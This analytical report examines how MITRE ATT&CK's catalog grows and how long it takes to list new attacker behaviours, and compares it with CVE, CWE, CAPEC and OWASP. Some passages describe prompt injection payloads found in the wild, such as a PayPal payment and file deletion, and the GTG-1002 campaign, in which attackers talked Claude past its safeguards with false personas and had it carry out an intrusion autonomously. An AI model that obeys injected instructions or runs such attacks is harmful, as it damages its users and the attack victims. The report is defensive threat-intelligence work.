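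None of the 23 entries has to be coded as "new behaviour" relative to version 18, but two could be relative to version 12. Query Public AI Services is the stronger candidate because few attackers could have used a public chatbot this way in October 2022, when version 12 was released. The entry on invisible characters is less certain because similar Unicode tricks may be older than the reports MITRE cites.

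In the industrial domain, nine of the 18 new sub-techniques replaced revoked techniques, so at least half are old entries. For example, MITRE turned Block Serial COM into Block Communications: Serial COM, and Module Firmware into Modify Firmware: Module Firmware. Their five parent techniques (Block Operational Technology Message, Block Communications, Insecure Credentials, Modify Firmware and Unauthorized Message) are new headings for the same material, which brings the number of reorganised entries to 14. The other nine sub-techniques need individual checks. PT Security mentions changes to two existing techniques, Remote System Discovery and Program Download, so some of the nine may only be finer divisions of those.

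In both domains, net growth is closer than gross additions to the number of new entries that might add coverage. In Enterprise, at most 5 new entries might add coverage, while net growth is 6 and gross additions are 23. In the industrial domain, at most 9 might, while net growth is 14 and gross additions are 23. Renumbered entries don't affect net growth, because each addition is offset by the removal of the entry it replaces. Net growth is still too high because a new parent technique usually has no removal to offset it.

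### New platforms and restored entries

Version 17 added VMware's virtual-machine system ESXi as a platform. ESXi Administration Command (T1675) clearly fits the code "new platform". The catalog has similar entries for cloud services and containers, and in all three cases the attacker issues commands through the system's own management tools.

MITRE also covered ESXi by widening existing entries, which a count of added entries would miss. For example, the entry on command history, which describes how attackers stop a system from recording the commands they type, now mentions ESXi. It cites a report on ESXi malware that Alexander Marvi and colleagues published on 29 September 2022. MITRE retrieved the report on 26 March 2025, four weeks before version 17, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense changelog. Attackers had therefore been working inside ESXi for at least 936 days before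 the catalog covered the platform.

Restored entries are rare, but they can account for much of the growth in a small domain. The Mobile catalog grew by one entry in version 20, from 124 to 125, and that entry was Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, a technique MITRE had retired years earlier. One of the three entries the catalog gained in version 18, Abuse Accessibility Features, was also restored. It had last appeared in version 6, more than five years earlier.

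A behaviour whose entry MITRE restores is not new, but a coder should check for reports of it from the years when it had no entry. If attackers were still using it, the versions from those years were stale because MITRE had removed an entry it should have kept. If attackers had stopped and later resumed, the restored entry reflects a real change in what they do.

### The additions in version 20

The Enterprise domain gained nine entries in version 20, five techniques and four sub-techniques. Rees marks nine entries as new:

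- Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699);
- Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), with two sub-techniques;
- one sub-technique under Stage Capabilities and one under Disable or Modify Tools;
- two more, which must be techniques, since the others already include all four sub-techniques.

The last two are probably data theft through AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, both mentioned in a Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). Attackers steal app-specific passwords, which are separate passwords for individual programs, to get around multi-factor authentication.

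Prompt injection means feeding an AI system instructions that its owner did not intend it to follow. In the indirect form, an attacker hides them in a web page, email or document for an AI agent to read. Attackers were using this form well before version 20. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two investigations from April. In one, Google searched an archive of two to three billion crawled pages a month and found malicious instructions among harmless pranks, such as telling the AI to "Tweet like a bird". The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, so some of these pages existed by November.

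The security firm Forcepoint found more specific attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that gave an agent complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and another that tried to make a coding assistant delete files. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but MITRE's admission rule requires use by real attackers, not large-scale success.

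Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) reports an earlier case, from July 2025, in which an update to the Amazon Q coding assistant contained a prompt telling the AI agent to delete files, shut down cloud servers and erase cloud data. Amazon's cloud division released a fix two days later. The prompt arrived in the program's own code rather than through a chat window or a web page, so two coders could reasonably disagree about whether the injection was direct or indirect. They would need to compare the case with MITRE's definitions of the two techniques. Under either classification, prompt injection counts as listed late when the comparison is with version 19, from April 2026.

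ATT&CK probably also listed data theft through AI agents late. MITRE's release notes for ATLAS, its separate catalog of attacks on AI systems, included Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation by 22 October 2025, almost a year before ATT&CK version 20. MITRE's *Indirect* shows that ATLAS also has an entry for indirect prompt injection. An ATLAS entry proves that MITRE had described the behaviour, but a coder would still need a dated attack to calculate a lag.

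That gives codes to three of the nine. The other six stay undetermined until a coder compares their descriptions with version 19, because the names alone aren't enough to code them. Anti-Automation Evasion, for instance, might overlap with Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion, an existing technique in which malware avoids running where analysts are watching it.

### The additions in version 18

Version 18 added a net 12 entries, made up of five techniques and seven sub-techniques. According to ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025), the additions covered automated software-building systems, the container manager Kubernetes, cloud databases and preparations for ransomware. MITRE numbers techniques roughly in the order it adds them, and the five numbered just before version 19's additions, T1677 to T1681, include Poisoned Pipeline Execution,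 Delay Execution, Selective Exclusion and Search Threat Vendor Data.

Delay Execution is the most likely of these to be a reorganisation of older material, because waiting before acting is a familiar way for malware to avoid automated analysis. Version 18 also includes a detection strategy for "Time-Based Evasion via Sleep, Timer Loops, and Delayed Execution". A coder would check whether version 17 already covered such delays under Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion. Container commands (T1059.013) and Backup Software Discovery (T1518.002) also appear among version 18's detection strategies and match ThaiCERT's description of the additions. The container entry may be a finer division of older ones. Backup Software Discovery describes attackers looking for backup programs, presumably to disable them before demanding a ransom, and may well have been added long after attackers began doing this.

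Another probable addition is the entry on disabling the firewall of a router or similar device. MITRE retrieved the entry's only reference on 22 September 2025, five weeks before version 18. The entry appears again among the 23 additions in version 19, after MITRE gave it a new number, so a sum of gross additions across releases would count it twice.

Coders need both the older text and a dated attack to give any of the 12 a final code. Until they have coded them all, 12 is an upper limit on the number of new behaviours in version 18 if MITRE removed nothing, and it should not be used as an estimate.

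### Listing lag in a small sample

Five behaviours from versions 17, 19 and 20 have at least one dated report to measure from.

| Behaviour | Version | Starting date | Listing lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Copy and Paste (ClickFix) | 17 | 1 March 2024: Proofpoint observes an attack | at least 417 days |
| Query Public AI Services | 19 | 14 February 2024: Microsoft publishes a report on attackers' use of AI | at least 804 days |
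| Invisible Unicode characters | 19 | 10 April 2025: Rodel Mendrez publishes a report on the phishing kit Tycoon2FA | at least 383 days |
| Fabricated audio, images and video | 19 | 5 November 2025: Google publishes a report on attackers' use of AI | at least 174 days |
| Prompt injection | 20 | July 2025: the Amazon Q update | at least 439 days |

The median lag is 417 days, or nearly fourteen months, and the range is 174 to 804 days. The starting dates for the three behaviours from version 19 are the publication dates of sources that MITRE cites, and the attacks came earlier. The prompt injection figure assumes a starting date of 31 July, the last day of the month, which gives the shortest possible lag from that case. Every figure, including the median, is therefore a minimum.

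The date for fabricated media is the least well supported. MITRE also cites a 2022 Europol report on deepfakes. If that report documents malicious use, the lag is at least 1,214 days instead of 174, and the median rises to 439. Leaving out fabricated media gives a median of 428. The median therefore barely changes, but the range depends heavily on one disputed source.

These five hand-picked examples cannot give a reliable average for the whole catalog. ClickFix was included because it became famous, and three of the other four involve AI, which security companies publish a lot about. An obscure method of tampering with routers might go unreported for much longer.

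The chatbot entry also shows that an entry can lag even when MITRE already knows of the behaviour. The retrieval date on the Microsoft report is 11 March 2024, less than four weeks after its publication. If that date is right, MITRE knew of the report more than two years before it gave the behaviour a separate entry, though it may have used the report for another entry in the meantime, such as the one on obtaining AI tools. The delay would then have come from a decision about how finely to divide the catalog, and publishing more often would not have shortened it.

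### Biases in the estimates

The most serious bias comes from behaviours that MITRE has not listed yet. A sample drawn from the catalog leaves them out, so it misses the slowest cases. For example, if attackers started using another behaviour on the day Proofpoint first saw ClickFix, and MITRE still had no entry for it when version 20 came out, its lag would already have been 956 days and still growing.

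Suppose an analyst found three such tricks, each of which had waited more than 804 days. The sample would then have eight behaviours, and its median would be halfway between the fourth and fifth values:

> median with three unlisted behaviours = (439 + 804) ÷ 2 = 622 days

The median would rise by almost half, even though none of the five original figures had changed. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients outlive a study, and they use survival analysis to include those patients without knowing how long they will survive. The same method would work here, but the analyst needs an outside source, such as incident reports or another catalog, to identify the behaviours missing from ATT&CK.

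Lags also look shorter when early attacks go unreported. Investigators may not recognise a new technique, and victims may keep it secret, so the first public report may come after many earlier uses. The references in ATT&CK don't solve this problem, because MITRE chooses them to explain and support an entry, not to identify the first case. Its entry on written content cites only two reports, from August 2025 and February 2026. Measuring from either one would give a lag of less than nine months, even though the entry covers writing fraudulent letters, which people were doing long before 2025.

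The opposite error is to start the count too early, from the first research on a technique instead of its first use in an attack. Help Net Security reports a claim by the Center for Internet Security that research on prompt injection goes back to 2013. Counting from that year would give a lag of about 13 years, most of it before anyone had deployed AI agents that attackers had reason to target.

Rewritten descriptions cause a different problem, because a revised entry can cover something the original did not. An analyst who looks up a 2022 attack on ESXi today might find a matching entry created long before the attack and wrongly conclude that the catalog already covered it, when MITRE added the reference to ESXi years after the attack. Coders therefore need to read the text as it stood in the older version.

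The number of modified entries is also an unreliable measure of changes in scope. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense changelog for version 19 lists both Direct Volume Access and Obfuscated Files or Information as modified. The entry version of Direct Volume Access rose from 2.3 to 3.0, its tactic changed from Defense Evasion to Stealth, and MITRE removed an old detection field, but the description shows no change. The changelog marks the description of Obfuscated Files or Information as changed, but the only differences are spaces before some citations.

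Security companies see more of some attacks than of others, which affects which behaviours look new to them. The programme of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference for users of the catalog, includes a talk in which Brian Donohue of Red Canary argues that attackers have mostly used the same small set of techniques for years. He attributes much of the apparent change to new technologies and to differences in what defenders can see. Consistent with his argument, none of the 23 Enterprise additions in version 19 was coded as clearly new since version 18. ClickFix is evidence against a strong form of the argument, because Red Canary ranked it eighth among the threats of 2025, the year MITRE first listed it.

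## Testing an old version against later attacks

Classifying MITRE's additions shows how the catalog changed, but for a defender still using an old version, it matters more how well that version covers later attacks. To measure this, an analyst can take an old version, collect attacks that began after its release, and count the attacker actions for which it has no entry. Dividing that count by the total number of actions in those attacks gives the share missing by use. The test covers whole attacks, including routine steps that get little publicity.

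### How to set up the test

Coders need the full text of the old version, which MITRE keeps on its website. They can use a printed matrix, such as MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), to find candidate techniques, but not to decide whether one fits an attack.

The attacks should come from incident reports chosen independently of MITRE, because ATT&CK's own references are reports that MITRE already found useful for writing or illustrating entries. Several companies may describe the same attack, so the analyst has to merge duplicates. In *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, Rahman, Basak and colleagues (2024) treated two reports as one attack if they named a common hacking group or piece of malware and came out within two months of each other. They checked this rule on random pairs of reports. The two reports described the same attack in 95% of pairs published less than a month apart, 85% of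 those one to two months apart, and 15% of those two to three months apart.

Before opening the catalog, someone should write down each action in ordinary words, such as "took passwords from a cloud storage service". Two coders then separately compare each action with the frozen text and choose one of four answers.

| Answer | When to use it | Example with version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific match | An entry describes the action in as much detail as the report does | A PowerShell command, under PowerShell |
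| Broad match | Only a parent technique or a more general entry covers it | A Lua script, under Command and Scripting Interpreter |
| No entry fits | The coder would have to stretch an entry's meaning | Talking an AI model out of its safeguards |
| Too vague | The report does not explain how the attacker did it | "Moved laterally" |

Lua, a small programming language, shows why broad matches need a separate answer. Version 12 covered malicious scripts in general, and MITRE added a sub-technique for Lua in version 16. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense changelog for that release cites several malware programs that used Lua, including PoetRAT. As with ClickFix, whether version 12 covered them depends on whether the analyst counts sub-techniques.

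Coders should give every unmatched behaviour a provisional name. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether ten misses are ten different behaviours or one behaviour ten times. They should also compare each action with the current version, because an action that neither version covers is not evidence that the old one has aged:

> share missing because of age = actions with an entry only in the current version ÷ all actions coded

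Ideally, different people code the two versions, because a coder who knows that MITRE later wrote an entry for a behaviour may be too quick to decide that the old version didn't cover it.

Matching ID numbers by computer is faster but creates false gaps. For example, T1685 replaced T1562 (Impair Defenses), so a 2026 report that uses T1685 would appear to describe something missing from version 12, even though version 12 covered disabling security software in detail.

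The sample also has to include enough separate attacks. Rahman and colleagues found an average of about 15.6 techniques per report, so 1,000 actions would come from only about 64 attacks. Actions within an attack are related, and one unusual attack can account for most of the misses. The analyst should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole attacks, because resampling single actions would make the margin too small.

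### A small trial with version 12

Four campaigns that MITRE added to ATT&CK in version 19 can illustrate the method. All four took place at least 19 months after the release of version 12 in October 2022. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns* summarises them:

- Operation AkaiRyū, a spying campaign against organisations in Japan and Central Europe between June and September 2024.
- Operation Digital Eye, an attack on IT service providers in Southern Europe in June and July 2024.
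- The Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign of September 2025, in which a likely Chinese group used Claude Code, the AI developer Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations.
- The 2025 Poland Wiper Attacks, in which Russian state hackers used data-destroying software against energy companies in December 2025.

The table lists 14 actions from these campaigns. Some details of the AI campaign come from Anthropic's own account, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026).

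| Campaign | Action | Entry in version 12 | More specific entry by version 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AkaiRyū | Sent targeted phishing emails | Phishing | not needed |
| Digital Eye | Controlled machines through Visual Studio Code tunnels | Broad match: Protocol Tunneling | IDE Tunneling |
| AI-orchestrated | Scanned internet-facing services | Active Scanning | not needed |
| AI-orchestrated | Exploited a flaw in a public web server | Exploit Public-Facing Application | not needed |
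| AI-orchestrated | Took SSH private keys | Private Keys | not needed |
| AI-orchestrated | Took access tokens from a cloud metadata service | Cloud Instance Metadata API | not needed |
| AI-orchestrated | Took credentials from AWS Secrets Manager | Broad match: Credentials from Password Stores | Cloud Secrets Management Stores |
| AI-orchestrated | Moved to other machines over SSH | SSH | not needed |
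| AI-orchestrated | Compressed data before removing it | Archive Collected Data | not needed |
| AI-orchestrated | Used crafted prompts and false personas to get past the AI's safeguards | No entry fits | possibly Direct Prompt Injection |
| AI-orchestrated | Let an AI agent choose and carry out successive steps | No entry fits | apparently none |
| Poland | Spread the malware through Windows Group Policy | Group Policy Modification | not needed |
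| Poland | Destroyed data | Data Destruction | not needed |
| Poland | Ran a wiper written in PowerShell | PowerShell | not needed |

Version 12 has a specific match for 10 of the 14 actions, a broad match for two and no match for the other two. Measured by use, it is therefore missing 14% of the actions (2 of 14), or 29% (4 of 14) if broad matches count as misses. Three more actions were described too vaguely to code, including Digital Eye's "custom lateral movement capabilities".

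The 14% figure is far too uncertain to use as an estimate. Both of version 12's misses come from the AI campaign, and it covered all five actions outside that campaign. Age explains at most one of the two misses, because version 20 apparently has no entry for the other either. A proper test would also use the investigators' full reports, which describe many more steps than these summaries.

Even a specific match does not guarantee that defenders were ready. In a case study of the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon, listed in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, high coverage of ATT&CK techniques hid gaps in how well the defences covered different ways of carrying out those techniques. The frozen-version test measures only whether the old list would have prompted a defender to prepare for an action.

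### Attackers use a small part of the catalog

The trial found few misses partly because attackers rely on a small number of well-known techniques. Rahman and colleagues measured this using version 12 and 667 reports from 2008 to 2022. They counted 10,370 mentions, where a mention is a report documenting a technique or sub-technique. Of the version's 594 entries, 60 accounted for 66.2% of the mentions, and the top 15 for 33.2%. The reports never mentioned 142 of the entries.

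The 60 common entries had about 114 mentions each on average, against 6.6 for the other 534. This makes it possible to estimate how much a defender with version 12 would miss. Version 20 has a net 112 more entries, or 16% of the current list. If attackers used them as often as the 534 less common ones, the calculation would be:

> mentions of the missing entries = 112 × 6.56 = 735
>
> share missing by use = 735 ÷ (10,370 + 735) = 6.6%

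So the old list would lack 16% of the entries, but those entries would account for only about 7% of recorded use. Their true share of use could well be lower, since many of the 112 additions only reorganise older material. But a single addition as popular as the common entries, as ClickFix may be, would add as many mentions as 17 ordinary additions.

The common techniques also seem to stay common. Rahman and colleagues tested each of the 594 entries for a trend in use between 2018 and 2022 and found no significant change for 562. Use rose for 27 entries and fell for five, none of which was among the 60 most common. But five years is a short period, and a gradual decline could easily go undetected.

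Attackers may use a technique that no report mentions. Kumarasinghe, Lekssays and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Ranking for Automated Adversarial Technique Annotation in Security Text*, found that 109 of the same 594 entries had no referenced report. That is fewer than 142, probably because Rahman and colleagues excluded many sources, such as social media posts and reports that described only one technique. Kumarasinghe and colleagues point out that investigators write reports from the traces an attack leaves. Preparations on the attacker's own computers leave few traces with the victim, so reports rarely mention them.

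### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic can see some of those preparations because attackers ask its models for help with them. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and mapped them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. About 99% of the observations belong to the Enterprise domain and the rest to Mobile.

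These are the newest large-scale figures on technique use, and they again show a concentration on part of the catalog. Version 18 had 691 Enterprise entries, so at least 209 of them, or 30%, did not appear. The four most common techniques were:

| Technique | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities | 69% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System | 55.9% |
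| Impair Defenses | 54.9% |

If each account contributed at least one observation per technique it used, these four supplied at least 2,034 of the 13,873 observations, or about 15%. The study doesn't give the share for the top 60 entries, so its concentration is hard to compare precisely with the earlier one.

The two datasets differ most on preparation. Develop Capabilities, which includes writing malware, belongs to the tactic Resource Development. Of the 10,514 examples of attacker behaviour that Rahman and colleagues took from version 12, only 219, or 2%, came under that tactic. Testing an old version could therefore give very different results for incident reports and for an AI developer's records, even if both described the same attackers. Anthropic's records are also incomplete, because they show only what people asked Claude to do. Some common methods, such as attacking cloud infrastructure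 and Active Directory, the Windows system for managing accounts on a network, appeared less often in them than in real-world attacks.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score assigns at most 35 points for the threat the person poses, 35 for how much the model could help and through what interface, and 30 for the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves.

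The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27), explaining only about 7% of the variation. The kind of technique mattered more. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (moving from one machine to another inside a network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

### GTG-1002 and the missing entry

GTG-1002, the group behind the AI-orchestrated campaign in the trial above, had the highest score of any account holder, the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk actors used similar numbers of techniques and tactics, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques.

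GTG-1002 was unusual in how it combined them. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to other software. The AI agent scanned networks, exploited a web server, collected credentials and used them to reach other systems, often choosing its next step without waiting for a person. Humans set the strategy and directed the final download of data. Guru and colleagues say that ATT&CK had no ID for this kind of autonomous orchestration, or for AI deciding where to go next in a network.

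MITRE had already added the campaign to the catalog when this was published in June 2026. Version 19, released in April, lists it by name and describes how the agents worked "with minimal human involvement". But a campaign records one operation and doesn't count as an entry. A defender who works through the list of techniques will find the separate steps but not the orchestration, which is described on the campaign page.

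Version 20 does not appear to fill the gap. MITRE says the release contains "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a new campaign page on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. None of the nine Enterprise entries it added seems to describe an AI agent running an attack, but MITRE could have expanded an older entry to cover this.

It isn't obvious that MITRE should add a technique for orchestration, which serves no single tactical goal. People combined techniques long before AI agents existed. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, used data on 115 hacking groups and 484 pieces of malware to find which techniques attackers tend to use together. Rahman and colleagues later found 425 recurring pairs in their 667 reports. In some pairs, attackers used one technique to prepare for the other. Researchers can therefore study combinations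 using the existing ATT&CK entries.

Such data would show that GTG-1002 used SSH after stealing keys, but not that a machine made the decision, perhaps within seconds. Defenders may need to know this, because they could have much less time to respond. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing techniques, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE. If MITRE adopted the proposal, the catalog could improve considerably without its number of entries changing. (A capability trigger that names single abilities could have the same weakness.)

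### Why a complete match proves little

All 13,873 observations matched something in version 18. If they were independent and coders had been free to reject every entry, this would be an extraordinary result. A common rule of thumb says that after no misses in *n* trials, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*:

> upper limit = 3 ÷ 13,873 = 0.02%

Version 18 probably missed more than it appears to have. In its next release, MITRE added Query Public AI Services, which closely matches how some of the 832 accounts had used Claude for reconnaissance. Anthropic's coders must have put this activity under older entries that MITRE soon judged insufficient.

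The method made a complete match likely. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to map to ATT&CK, which may have excluded activity that was hard to describe in its terms. They do not mention a "no entry fits" option or report how often coders agreed. People who must choose from a list generally choose something, and with 691 entries, one is nearly always close enough.

The timing also makes the study a poor test of whether the catalog had aged. MITRE released version 18 on 28 October 2025, more than halfway through the study period, so Guru and colleagues were comparing most of the activity period with a newer list. Mapping the same summaries to version 12 or 16, with the option to choose no entry, would be much more informative.

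The results also call for some caution because Anthropic is both developer and investigator. The company chose the accounts, summarised them, designed the score and used Claude to grade technical skill. The published data are anonymised, so outsiders can't repeat the coding. Anthropic also supplied an analysis for Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, but that was not an independent check.

The claim about orchestration is also somewhat circular. The risk score gives the most interface points to automated access and agentic coding tools, so an autonomous attack was bound to score high on that part. But 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code and only GTG-1002 stood out in this way, so the interface points cannot be the whole explanation. The description of the attack is more persuasive than the score because it includes specific decisions by the agent that the list of techniques does not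 record.

The study is good evidence that attackers use AI for many familiar techniques, but weak evidence about how much version 18 missed. An outside team could settle how much it missed without much work by recoding a random sample of the summaries. Anthropic would have to give the team access to the summaries, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

### Estimating behaviours the sample has not caught

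Even a well-designed test will miss rare behaviours that happen not to occur in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how many observations would still bring something new:

> chance that the next observation is an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all observations

This works because an observation removed at random from the sample would be new to the rest only if no other observation shared its type. The proportion of observations that are the only example of their type therefore estimates how often the next one will be of a new type.

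Suppose coders record 1,000 actions and find 30 behaviours that occur only once. The estimate is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%, so about three of the next 100 actions should be of a kind they have not seen. Now suppose that 10 of the 30 behaviours have no entry in the catalog. If the coding form has no "no entry fits" option, the coders will put these 10 under the nearest entries, most of which already have other examples. Only 20 behaviours then occur once:

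> estimate with free coding = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%
>
> estimate with forced coding = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

The forced estimate is too low, and because the form can't record anything unlisted, it measures the chance of meeting a *listed* entry that the sample has not yet included. Adding a single "other" box would not help, because ten different behaviours recorded there would look like one behaviour seen ten times, and the estimate would still be 2%.

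The threat-report data have this limitation. Rahman and colleagues don't say how many entries had exactly one mention, but their figures suggest a maximum. They put 508 rarely mentioned entries in a group with no clear trend, and the median entry in that group appeared in 0.3% of reports, or two of 667. About half of the group, or 254 entries, can therefore have had fewer than two mentions. If the 142 entries with no mentions all belong to this group, at most about 112 had exactly one:

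> estimate = 112 ÷ 10,370 = 1.1% at most

The next mention in a similar report would thus have at most about a 1% chance of referring to an entry that the 667 reports had not mentioned. This estimate does not cover attacks missing from ATT&CK, because the researchers took their mapping from MITRE's own data, in which every mention already belongs to an entry.

The estimate also assumes that the next observation comes from the same population as the sample. It can account for behaviours that attackers were already using and coders had not yet seen, but not for those that attackers will invent next year. Related actions within one attack make the estimate even less reliable, so it is safer to count each behaviour once per attack.

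Anthropic's data could have supported a useful estimate if unmatched behaviours had been given provisional names. For instance, if GTG-1002 was the only account to use autonomous orchestration, that behaviour would have added one to the number of types seen once, whereas it added nothing under the mapping that Guru and colleagues used.

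## Comparing growth across other security catalogs

A catalog's growth rate depends partly on how broadly its editors define each entry. Other public catalogs of computer attacks, and of the flaws that make them possible, use broader or narrower entries than ATT&CK. Over the two years to autumn 2026, the catalog with the narrowest entries grew by about 22% a year, while the one with the broadest did not grow.

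Four of them are useful for comparison:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual vulnerabilities, such as a flaw in certain versions of one program. MITRE started it in 1999, and more than 500 organisations now publish records in it.
- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), also from MITRE, lists the kinds of mistake in software and hardware that lead to vulnerabilities.
- CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), a third MITRE catalog, lists the patterns that attackers follow to exploit those weaknesses.
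- The OWASP Top 10 ranks ten broad categories of risk to web applications. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, revises it every few years.

### Growth over the same two years

| Catalog | What one entry describes | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2026 | Net additions a year | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | One vulnerability | about 248,000 | about 364,000 | about 60,000 | 22% |
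| ATT&CK Enterprise | A technique or sub-technique | 656 | 706 | 25 | 3.7% |
| CWE | A kind of weakness | 940 | 956 | 8 | 0.9% |
| CAPEC | An attack pattern | 559 | 559 | 0 | 0% |
| OWASP Top 10 | A category of risk | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The CWE figures are for version 4.16, from MITRE's *News & Events* (2024), and version 5.0, from MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The CAPEC figure comes from MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9*, which dates from January 2023 and is still the latest version.

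The CVE totals are estimates, pieced together from several counts:

> records at the end of 2025 = about 308,000
>
> published from October 2024 to December 2025 = (39,962 − 28,392) + 48,185 = 59,755
>
> records at the end of September 2024 = 308,000 − 59,755 = about 248,000
>
> published from January to August 2026 = 15,176 + 41,000 = 56,176
>
> records at the end of August 2026 = 308,000 + 56,176 = about 364,000
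>
> growth per year = (364 ÷ 248)^(12/23) − 1 = 22%

Vectra AI's *CVE explained* gives the analyst Jerry Gamblin's figures for the whole catalog (308,000), for 2024 (39,962) and for 2025 (48,185). The count for the first nine months of 2024 (28,392) comes from the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), and the count for the first quarter of 2026 (15,176) comes from its *CVE Announce* (2026). The other 41,000 are the sum of five monthly counts in SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026). Mixing these sources seems safe, because SOCRadar's counts for the last quarter of 2025 add up to 12,790, close to the CVE Program's figure of 12,796.

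Published growth figures for CVE often measure the change in the number of records published per year, not the growth of the whole catalog. In 2025 the number of records published rose by 20.6%, while the catalog grew by 18.5%. The gap was much larger in 2019, when the CVE Program published only 5% more records than in 2018 but the catalog grew by about 16%. Only the growth of the whole catalog is comparable with the rates for ATT&CK.

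Much of CVE's growth comes from changes in who reports vulnerabilities. In October 2016, the CVE Program began requiring its partner organisations to publish their own records. It also recruited more partners, increasing their number from 24 in 2016 to 78 in 2017. Over the same period, the number of records published per year rose from 6,457 to 14,644, an increase unlikely to be due only to programmers making more mistakes.

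*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that 46% more CVE records were published from January to April than a February forecast had predicted, and attributed nearly all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their output. It raised the forecast for the year from 43,757 to 65,632. The new forecast is probably still too low, since about 56,000 records had been published by the end of August, including 10,536 that month. The CVE Program links a surge in reserved CVE numbers early in the year to AI tools that find vulnerabilities. *Software vulnerabilities published per month* (Poleg) concludes that the count of published vulnerabilities measures reporting activity, not how insecure software is.

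Even in CVE, an entry doesn't always correspond to one vulnerability. In *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, Jericho (2026) compares the 48,175 records he counted for 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities the database VulnDB tracked that year. He infers that at least 4,000 records, or about 8%, did not represent distinct vulnerabilities. VulnDB also lists more than 116,000 vulnerabilities that have no CVE number. Jericho wrote this for Flashpoint, which sells VulnDB, so he had a reason to stress CVE's gaps, but the comparison still shows that another editor would have reached a different total.

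CWE, like ATT&CK, grew fastest when its scope changed. It had 808 weaknesses in September 2019 (MITRE, 2019), and the following month MITRE decided to add hardware weaknesses. By version 4.3, in December 2020, it had 916, and 20 of the 26 weaknesses added in that version concerned hardware. It has gained a net 40 weaknesses in the nearly six years since.

### One attack in five catalogs

A flaw in Kestra, an open-source program for automating workflows, shows why the rates differ so much. In versions before 1.3.7, an attacker could hide database commands in a link to Kestra's search function. If a logged-in user opened the link, the database ran the commands, which could run programs on the server. This method, SQL injection, is decades old. The table shows where this attack belongs in each catalog.

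| Catalog | Entry | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2026-34612 | One new record |
| CWE | CWE-89, SQL injection | None |
| CAPEC | CAPEC-66, SQL Injection | None |
| ATT&CK | Exploit Public-Facing Application, if the server faces the internet | None |
| OWASP Top 10 | Injection | None |

CVE gained a record because nobody had reported this flaw in this program before. In the other four catalogs, the attack is another example of something their editors listed long ago. It could affect OWASP's ranking but not the length of its list. Injection fell from third place in 2021 to fifth in 2025, which OWASP's researchers attribute partly to better design practices, according to CPO Magazine.

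People can disagree about which existing entry a vulnerability belongs to. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) compares labels from the security firm VulnCheck with those of NIST, the American standards agency. VulnCheck filed CVE-2019-25676 under cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. NIST listed SQL injection and noted that VulnCheck had not given every weakness that applied. Such disagreements affect rankings of weaknesses by frequency, but not the number of entries in CVE or CWE.

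Prompt injection followed a different course because the editors changed their minds about whether it was new. In July 2024, MITRE included an example of it among the additions to existing entries in CWE version 4.15. In November, version 4.16 added a separate entry, CWE-1427, for software that builds prompts so that the AI model can't tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. ATT&CK's techniques for prompt injection followed 693 days later. The admission rules may explain part of that delay, since a weakness can enter CWE before anyone has exploited it.

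### Why broad categories grow slowly

A catalog grows when someone finds a case that its existing entries don't cover:

> new entries = new cases × share of cases that fit no existing entry

In CVE, the share is close to 1 by definition, since every distinct vulnerability should get its own record. In CWE it is tiny. Between versions 4.16 and 5.0, MITRE added at least 20 weaknesses while CVE gained about 116,000 records, or roughly one new weakness for every 5,800 new vulnerabilities. The true share is probably even lower, because some weaknesses come from other sources. CWE-1461, for example, came from a working group of hardware specialists who wanted to fill a gap in the list.

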